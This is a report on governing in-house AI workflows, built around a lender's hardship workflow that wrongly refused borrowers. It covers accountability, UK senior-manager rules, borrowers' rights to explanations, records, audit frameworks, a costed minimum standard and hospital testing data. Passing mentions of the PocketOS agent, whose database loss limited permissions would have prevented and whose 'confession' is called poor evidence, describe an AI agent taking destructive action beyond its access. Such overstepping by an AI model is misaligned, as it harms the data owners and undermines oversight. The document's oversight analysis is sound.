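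Small payments may not persuade a company to look for the fault. If two of the ten borrowers complain each month and each wins $800, the lender pays $1,600 a month. Checking the workflow's decisions each month, as described earlier, takes 80 hours, which costs $2,400 at $30 an hour. A manager who considers only the legal bill would save money by skipping the check and paying the borrowers who complain. A large regulatory settlement would change this calculation only if the manager expected one.

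### Who knew what at the lender?

Thompson's approach works better than looking for a single culprit. The table covers what each person or group knew about the workflow when it began refusing borrowers automatically, and what they could have changed.

| Role | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who built it | The prompts and the 30 test cases | The prompts, until the analyst left |
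| Manager who put it to use | That nobody independent had tested it, and that refusals went out at five o'clock | How the team used it |
| Officer reviewing letters | The details of a case, if there was time to open the file | One case at a time |
| Technology team | What the login could reach | The login and the logs |
| Model supplier | The model's general weaknesses | The model, but not the prompts |
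| Executive in charge of lending | How much time it saved, but perhaps not that it made decisions | Staffing, the validation queue and the rules on exemptions |

Nobody in the table knew that the workflow misread weekly wages. The manager is still the most responsible, because they knew the tool was untested and chose to let its refusals take effect. The analyst built a drafting aid and is at fault mainly if they presented 30 correct answers as proof that it was ready to decide cases. An officer who never had time to open the payslip bears little responsibility, but one who noticed the error and corrected only that case bears more if the lender had given officers someone to report it to.

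The executive may not have known that the workflow existed, but that is a weak excuse, because only the executive could have demanded a list of such tools. The executive also let the validation queue grow to 66 weeks, which gave the manager a reason to avoid it. The supplier should answer for any weakness it concealed, and the technology team for a login with unnecessary permissions.

This division is fair but of little use to the borrower, who would have to collect six partial explanations. That is the reason for naming one owner for the whole workflow, including the parts that other people built. The owner may not be the person most at fault, but they need the power to change the workflow and switch it off. Otherwise, the lender has only chosen a more senior person to blame for failures they cannot prevent. In practice, the acting chairman of the humanities endowment had no such power.

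If holding individuals accountable means the lender disciplines whoever reports a fault, staff will stop reporting faults. Earnest's settlement addresses this by requiring a way for anyone at the company to raise concerns about algorithmic bias "without repercussions".

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

British law requires financial firms to name responsible individuals. According to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026), the regime began in 2016 in response to problems that emerged during the financial crisis. Each senior manager is responsible for part of the business. As DAC Beachcroft explains, they must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part is controlled effectively and meets regulatory requirements, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against individuals who breach its conduct rules.

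To penalise a senior manager when something goes wrong, the regulator has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Such penalties have been rare. One followed a failure at the bank TSB, which locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in 2018. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank managed its main technology supplier properly. An executive at a British lender could face a similar question about relying on a language model's supplier.

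AI makes it harder to judge what is reasonable. The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 found the regulatory framework sound but under strain, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). The software vendor Curvestone says the review found little difficulty when AI supports a person's decision. The strain appears when people only approve or observe what AI does, because they then find it harder to show that they had meaningful control. The lender's refusals fell into this category once it began sending them automatically. CMS's *The Mills Review* says how "reasonable steps" applies is an open question.

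The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found that, even before AI agents arrived, many senior managers were concerned about what "reasonable steps" meant in their business and looked to the regulator for an answer. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes how a committee of MPs asked the FCA in January 2026 to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused by AI.

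The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA published a page on its approach to agents and, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. The reminder makes clear who is accountable, but an executive couldn't tell from it alone whether a 300-case test would be enough.

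The regime's main advantage is that it assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. An executive who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps has a personal reason to ask which tools decide cases and who tested them. The Bank of England says the regime is widely seen as having made firms safer, but it is a regulator describing its own regime, and the regime's effect would be hard to separate from that of other reforms since the crisis. The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. The regime places no equivalent duty on employers or charities outside financial services.

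### Can the borrower find out and object?

Naming a responsible person doesn't help a borrower who never learns that the lender misread a payslip. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The reasons also have to be true, and the Earnest case shows how ordinary software can make them false. According to the state, employees who refused an application had to pick reasons from a drop-down menu. The menu left out some of the factors in the company's models, including ones based on the applicant's school, so employees picked a different reason. When a model didn't generate a specific reason, an employee had to work out why it had refused the applicant without being able to see how it made the decision.

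The hardship workflow could break the same rule in a way that is harder to notice, because a separate step writes the reasons and they may not be the real ones. Even a true reason can be too vague to help. A borrower who is told only "insufficient income" can't see that their wage was misread, but if the notice said "we used a monthly income of $600", they could spot the mistake at once.

However, many hardship borrowers may have no right to reasons under this Act. Its rules don't require reasons when a lender acts on an account because the borrower is in default or behind on payments, and people asking for hardship relief often are. For borrowers who are up to date, lawyers can dispute whether asking to change an existing loan counts as applying for credit. Separate rules may help people with mortgages, but someone applying for a new loan generally has a clearer right to an explanation than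 someone about to lose their home over an existing one.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. After the SCHUFA judgment, if a score determines the outcome, a lender can't avoid these rules just by having an officer sign the letters.

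The Court of Justice of the EU went further in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula did not meet this requirement. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough. In the case of the misread payslip, the lender could tell the borrower that an income of $2,600 would have led to approval. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

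In February 2026, Britain loosened its version of these rules, giving organisations more freedom to make significant decisions solely by automated means. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records. A British lender would therefore need a stronger legal basis to refuse requests automatically if its workflow relied on doctors' letters than if it used only payslips.

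The US rule applies whether a person or software made the decision, but gives the borrower no general right to have it reviewed. The European rules provide that right, but a lender that believes its officers make the decisions won't offer a review, and the borrower can't easily prove otherwise.

### The records needed to reconstruct a decision

To explain the refusal a year later, someone at the lender would need:

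- the request and every attachment, as the workflow received them
- the output of each step, including the monthly income of $600
- the version of each prompt, of the hardship policy and of the language model, with its settings
- the account data from step three
- the name of any officer who reviewed the case, what they could see and what they changed
- the letter, and the name of the person who authorised automatic refusals.

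Running the case again is a poor substitute, because the model may give a different answer or may no longer be available. Asking the model to explain its decision would produce no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession.

Earnest's settlement contains a similar list for credit models. The company must keep a record of the inputs for each application, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction and the outcome. It must also document its decisions and keep that documentation for four years. US credit rules otherwise require lenders to keep most records of consumer applications for 25 months. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs from high-risk systems, so the logs could be deleted before a borrower finds a lawyer.

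Keeping everything also creates a privacy risk. At 2,000 requests a month, four years of records would contain 96,000 requests, including people's payslips and doctors' letters, so the lender would have to limit who can open them.

Ferguson said in a speech that "audit trails tell the real story". Based on that remark, the columnist Zweifel-Keegan predicts that companies will need logs showing who authorised an agent's task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. No federal rule requires such logs.

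An organisation with missing records may lose arguments it could have won. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an "adverse inference" (an assumption that a party withheld evidence because it would hurt its case) and accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way.

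The borrower could not count on the same result. A court can draw an adverse inference when a party fails to produce evidence without a sufficient explanation, but the lender could truthfully say that it never stored the income figure. The court might accept that explanation or treat the lack of records as carelessness. The borrower also has to bring a claim first, and Moffatt could do so only because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A borrower whose wage the workflow misread in step two would not see the error and so could not record it.

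## What should be the minimum before use?

Borrowers can't complain about mistakes they can't see, so the lender has to look for mistakes itself before the workflow affects anyone. Full validation would find the most mistakes, but the lender's validation queue is 66 weeks long and managers bypass it. A minimum standard is a smaller set of checks that every in-house workflow has to pass before use, however harmless or urgent it seems.

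### Published proposals

Outside auditors usually arrive after a system has affected people, and can often examine only its outputs. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) therefore proposes that organisations audit their own AI systems before launch, using employees with access to the data and documents. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. During mapping, they record who worked on it and start listing the ways it could fail, so that testing can begin with the worst. An analyst and a hardship officer could make such a list in an afternoon, and would probably include misreading the pay period.

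Raji and colleagues compare a tool that screens for child abuse with a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The screening tool's mistakes could separate a family or leave a child in danger, while the booth's would mostly disappoint customers. They allow a lighter audit where less is at stake, but leave open how an organisation should choose which systems to audit. An organisation with dozens of prompts written in-house needs to settle that first. The audit also measures a system against the organisation's own principles, so a lender with vague principles could pass easily.

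Proposals from 2026 put more emphasis on sorting systems by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) bases the criteria for releasing an agent on its autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its setting. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for drug development, sorts risk into five bands and requires eight controls, including traceable behaviour, before anyone tests an agent's behaviour. That order makes sense because a test result means little if nobody recorded which version was tested.

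*CAGE-1* (2026) sets five readiness levels, from an experiment with no access to live systems to an agent that carries out approved workflows under continuous monitoring. It calls for formal evaluation of high-risk agents at the top two levels, where agents act without approval for each step. But the two DOGE tools, which are the best-documented failures, only sorted documents and handed the results to people, so they would probably have counted as Level 1, the second-lowest. Under a scale based on autonomy alone, neither tool would have needed formal evaluation.

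*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) offers a practical checklist. Before deployment, an organisation should log every step an agent takes, identify the likely failures in its field and turn its requirements into measurable pass marks. It should also decide which actions a person reviews beforehand, which afterwards and which not at all.

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a minimal set of 14 elements for small and medium-sized companies, including a register, an owner, an audit trail and an off switch. Its 90-day plan for a first agent includes a period when the agent runs silently alongside staff. Koch and Wellbrock describe the framework as conceptual and say it still needs testing in real companies.

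Adding up ratings can hide a severe risk. Koch and Wellbrock suggest scoring each candidate process from 1 to 5 on nine features, such as how often the work occurs and how much risk it carries, and adding up the scores. A process with the worst possible score for risk could still total 41 out of 45, which makes it a "strong pilot candidate". They guard against this with a separate list of unsuitable starting points, including employment and salary decisions. A minimum standard should have a similar safeguard, so that convenience never makes up for severe harm.

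These proposals and the OCC's framework broadly agree that an organisation should control a tool more tightly when a mistake would do more harm. Most also call for written limits on what the tool may do, restricted access and usable records. People outside the organisation get less attention. For example, none of Koch and Wellbrock's 14 elements gives customers notice or a way to appeal.

### A candidate floor, item by item

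The floor assessed here has 11 items, and a later table gives their cost at the lender.

Every workflow needs an inventory entry with a named owner. Otherwise, if the analyst who built it leaves, nobody has a duty to fix it. Teams can evade this requirement by leaving the workflow off the inventory or by naming an executive who has never heard of it. An opinion article in American Banker calls for naming a person, "not the committee, not the function". The owner should sign the entry and be able to switch the workflow off without asking anyone.

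A written purpose and a list of forbidden uses help keep a workflow from drifting into other uses. Koch and Wellbrock fit both on one page, along with the data sources and the shutdown procedure. Prohibitions are harder to stretch than a purpose such as "supports the hardship team", which would cover almost anything. If the page had prohibited the workflow from refusing a request before an officer had read the file, the manager who arranged the five o'clock refusals would have had to break a written rule.

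A workflow's risk rating determines how much checking it gets. The rating should depend on what happens to the person if the output is wrong, and on whether the organisation can put it right, including the effects of anything the person did in the meantime. A team could easily evade the checks by calling its workflow a productivity aid, so someone outside the team should confirm the rating. Categories can also be too broad. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that markets and regulators once treated all AAA-rated debt as low risk, whether it came from sound companies or from repackaged mortgage securities. A lender that rates every "document summariser" as low risk would make the same mistake, because one may summarise meetings and another doctors' letters.

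Testing the workflow on representative past cases can show where it misreads wages and which rules are vague. This check takes the most work, and a builder who picks the cases and marks the answers can easily rig it. Someone else should therefore choose the cases and set the pass mark, and an officer should decide each case without seeing the workflow's answer.

Checking results across affected groups finds unequal treatment that a good average can hide. A team could do only the easiest part, swapping names in test cases, so the owner should have to say which groups the workflow might serve badly and show results for each.

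Limited permissions would have saved PocketOS's database. Setting them up takes a few hours, and builders bypass them by running the workflow under their own login. Koch and Wellbrock say an agent should have its own identity, only the access it needs, and credentials that the company can revoke.

The workflow should keep a record of each decision, because without one nobody can explain a refusal later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends keeping an agent's logs at least until the rollout ends, but that may not be long enough if a borrower complains a year later. A team can nominally meet this requirement by storing only the final letter. To test whether the records are adequate, someone should pick an old case at random and try to reconstruct the decision from them.

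An organisation also needs a way to stop the workflow and undo what it did. Stopping it is quick, but undoing what it did requires a list of everyone affected and staff to reopen their cases. Many organisations could write such a procedure without ever trying it, so the minimum should include one rehearsal before launch.

Notice and appeal catch mistakes that only the borrower can recognise, such as a monthly income of $600 that should be $2,600. A lender could evade these requirements with a notice that says only that it "may use automated tools", or with an appeal that runs the same workflow again. The notice should state the main facts the workflow used, and a person who can see the original documents should hear the appeal. Since appeals put the work on the borrower, they can't replace the test.

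The lender should rerun the test when the model is updated, when the workflow is put to a new use, or when officers change how they use its output. People evade this requirement by calling a change minor, and a supplier may change a model without announcing it, so the lender should also rerun the test on a schedule.

An expiry date is easy to set and stops a temporary approval from becoming permanent, as the approval for JPMorgan's spreadsheet did. Managers can defeat it by renewing every approval automatically, unless the workflow's login stops working on that date and renewal requires a new test.

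### Three tiers, and the cost to the lender

A low-tier workflow, such as a prompt that tidies meeting notes, helps the person who uses it and doesn't affect anyone's case. A medium-tier workflow informs decisions about people, or makes decisions whose mistakes mainly harm the organisation. The hardship workflow would fit the medium tier if it granted relief by itself and sent every likely refusal to an officer with time to read the file.

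The table estimates the cost of that version in eight-hour staff days, assuming that an officer needs 15 minutes to decide a request.

| Item | Low tier | Medium tier | Days, medium tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | One line and a name | Full entry, signed by the owner | 0.25 |
| Purpose and forbidden uses | One sentence | One page | 0.5 |
| Rating | The builder answers two questions | Someone outside the team confirms it | 0.25 |
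| Test on past cases | The builder's own trial | 100 random cases, decided independently by an officer | 3.5 |
| Check across groups | None | Name swaps, plus 50 cases with irregular pay | 2.5 |
| Permissions | No power to send or change anything | Its own login, with only the access it needs | 0.5 |
| Records | None | Inputs, steps, versions and outcome | 1.5 |
| Stop and undo | The user stops using it | A rehearsed procedure | 1 |
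| Notice and appeal | None | A notice with the facts used, and a person to hear appeals | 1 |
| Retesting | None | A repeatable test, about half a day per run | 0.5 |
| Expiry | One year | Six months | 0 |
| Total | About half an hour | | 11.5 |

The medium tier takes more than twice as much staff time as building the workflow, which took the analyst a week. But if the workflow approves 1,600 of the 2,000 monthly requests by itself, it saves officers 400 hours a month, or 50 staff days. The lender would recover the time spent in about a week.

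A test of 100 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. The lender can accept that when most of the mistakes cost it some money, but not when they could cost borrowers their homes. The following uses belong in the high tier and should wait for full validation:

- refusing, dismissing or penalising someone without a person deciding the case, where it affects their home, work, income, credit, health or liberty
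- ranking people when nobody will read the cases at the bottom
- taking actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a record
- cancelling services on which someone's safety depends.

If experienced staff can't agree on the right answers, the organisation should clarify its policy before automating anything. In the meantime, it can run a high-tier workflow silently or use a medium-tier version.

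Full validation of automatic refusals would take the lender about 40 more staff days. Two officers would separately decide 300 new cases and a third would settle disagreements, which would take about 20 days in total. Reading the results of a month's silent running would take ten days, and a validator might need another ten to compare the prompts with the policy and try to make the workflow fail. Automating the 400 refusals would save 100 hours a month, so the lender would recover the time spent on validation in just over three months.

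### Would the floor have exposed the two government failures?

The test would probably have been enough at the Department of Veterans Affairs. A contracting officer who checked 100 flagged contracts against the originals would very likely have found services that patients needed. The officer would have been less certain to catch the false $34 million values. If the tool processed all 76,000 contracts, about 1.4% had that value, so a random sample of 100 had roughly a 77% chance of including one. Sorting the results by value would have revealed the error at once, which is a reason to check extreme results as well as random ones.

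The rating would have required someone to consider what happens when maintenance of a ceiling lift stops. A notice giving the tool's reasons and the value it had extracted would have let contractors correct both. Limited permissions, an off switch and an expiry date would have exposed nothing, because the tool only produced a list and the damage occurred within weeks. A named owner would have helped only if the department had chosen an official who answered for the cancellations, since readers of Lavingia's blog already knew who had written the code.

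At the humanities endowment, almost any specialist who reviewed a sample of the answers would have questioned those about Roman law and the Boston Pops. If the endowment had required a written purpose and an independent reader, a lawyer would have seen the criterion before anyone lost a grant. With notice, scholars would have known what to dispute, and a proper record would have spared them months of litigation over documents. A check across groups would have shown that projects about minorities fared badly, though this would probably not have surprised Fox, who had looked for such projects.

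Minimum requirements can expose a failure without preventing it. The endowment's acting chairman objected, and DOGE staff overruled him. The requirements work best with people who would be sorry to find an error, but mainly leave evidence for a court when people want the outcome anyway.

### Do organisations test when guidance tells them to?

US hospitals provide the best evidence. They have long used predictive models, such as those that estimate which patients will get worse, and several organisations recommend testing these models for performance and fairness. In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues found that 61% of the hospitals using them had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals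 that predicted risks for inpatients were more likely to test than those that automated billing or planned outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly saw administrative uses as less risky. The lender's manager made much the same assumption about the hardship workflow.

Those low figures depend partly on the counting method. ONC, the US government's health technology office, counts hospitals that test all or most of their models separately from those that test only some.

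| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |

Testing therefore became more thorough within a year, although hardly any more hospitals started testing. But in 2024, 15% of hospitals said they didn't know whether they tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they tested for bias, even though the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's health technology. Three-quarters said that more than one group was accountable for evaluation. That could mean that there are several layers of review, or that each group leaves the work to another.

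*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined whether hospitals tested their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. In 2024, 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three for most or all of their models, and 32.6% did none of the three that widely. The hospitals reported their own practices, and what they counted as "evaluated" could range from a proper validation to a trial of 30 cases.

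Hospitals that tested thoroughly seem to have adopted generative AI later. Among those with all three practices, 40% already used it and another 40% planned to within a year, compared with 61% and 18% among those with only one. The survey can't show that thorough testing caused the delay.

Newer figures show that use is growing quickly, but not how much testing accompanies it. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 61% of hospitals had generative AI built into their patient record systems in 2025, up from 31.5% a year earlier. Counting separate tools as well, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, and 29% of those had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this self-developed AI is mostly commercial models that staff have adapted, for instance by writing prompts, as the lender's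 analyst did. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports significant gaps in validation and testing environments, but it relies on the accounts of only about two dozen health system leaders.

Recommendations lead many hospitals to test their models, but a large minority do not test most of theirs. Hospitals are used to clinical evidence and outside inspection, so a typical employer or grant-maker probably tests less.

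### Objections to a floor

Staff who face 11 requirements may stop mentioning their prompts. Koch and Wellbrock expect something similar from employees who fear replacement or surveillance. The low tier largely solves this problem, since registering a tool in half an hour is easier than hiding it. But a manager could still avoid 11.5 days of work by keeping quiet, so the minimum needs some means of enforcement.

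Small organisations have a stronger complaint, because testing takes them almost as much staff time as it takes large ones. A charity that awards 40 grants a year might save an hour on each by having a workflow assess the applications. That is five staff days a year, less than half the time medium-tier testing requires, so the charity should keep deciding by hand and use AI for low-tier work. This leaves small organisations with fewer of the benefits. Trade bodies could help by sharing test cases and lists of known failures, though each organisation would still have to test its own policy and prompts.

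The hospital figures suggest that a lack of resources may not stop small organisations from adopting these tools. Richwine and colleagues found that small rural "critical access" hospitals were about 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after allowing for other differences. For generative AI, the gap was about 3 points and could be due to chance. Hospitals with less practice in testing models may therefore be adopting generative AI almost as readily as the rest.

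Another objection is that nobody tested the human process either. This is usually true, but it is a reason to test both processes rather than neither, and the minimum test helps to do that. The officer decides 100 old cases without seeing the original decisions, so the lender can also count how often the officer and the original decision-maker disagree. If they disagree on 12 cases and the workflow disagrees with the officer on five, the lender has a good argument for using the workflow.

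Checklists can turn into formalities. Raji and colleagues warn against applying them blindly and advise avoiding yes-or-no questions. Instead of "Did you test the workflow?", which people can simply tick, a checklist can include "Which cases did it get wrong, and what did you change?", which requires an answer that someone else can check. Attaching the test cases to the inventory entry makes a false answer even riskier.

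Raji and colleagues call auditing "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and consider the delay worthwhile. Reviewers from another team can check medium-tier tools, though, so those tools don't have to wait in the validation queue. Two or three people could finish the 11.5 days of work in about two weeks. Sorting tools into tiers would also shorten the queue for those that still need full validation. If seven of the ten tools ahead of the hardship workflow belong in lower tiers, its wait falls from 66 weeks to 24.

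### Ways to enforce it

Liability gives organisations a reason to adopt a minimum standard, but it takes effect late and only when someone sues or a regulator investigates. Its main use is to give organisations a reason to keep the required test results as a defence.

Supervisors can act earlier. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, but those on controls over an AI system's life cycle start in October 2028, a year later than the draft had proposed. An unchecked workflow could decide many cases before then.

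Accreditation could play a similar role for hospitals. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI. One of its five areas includes monitoring and validating safety performance. The certification is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026). If the Joint Commission made it part of ordinary accreditation, a hospital that skipped local testing would risk losing its accreditation.

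An organisation can adopt an internal policy immediately, but the people it restrains are often the ones who apply it. The lender could weaken the manager's incentive to use unregistered tools by not counting the time they save towards a team's targets.

A technical gate depends less on goodwill. The lender's technology team could refuse to connect any workflow to customer accounts or outgoing letters unless its inventory entry shows a current approval, and could make the login expire with that approval. The analyst would have needed approval to add the account look-up, and the manager would have needed separate approval to automate the letters. The gate works only if the lender can tell software from staff. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an AI agent's activity from a person's.

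A gate also can't stop someone from pasting text into a chatbot, which is all that Fox did at the humanities endowment. Auditors can look for such cases by starting from the decisions instead of the inventory, picking refusal letters at random and asking how each decision was made, including who or what read the file. If an unregistered tool contributed to a tenth of the lender's refusals, a sample of 30 letters would have a 96% chance of including at least one such refusal.
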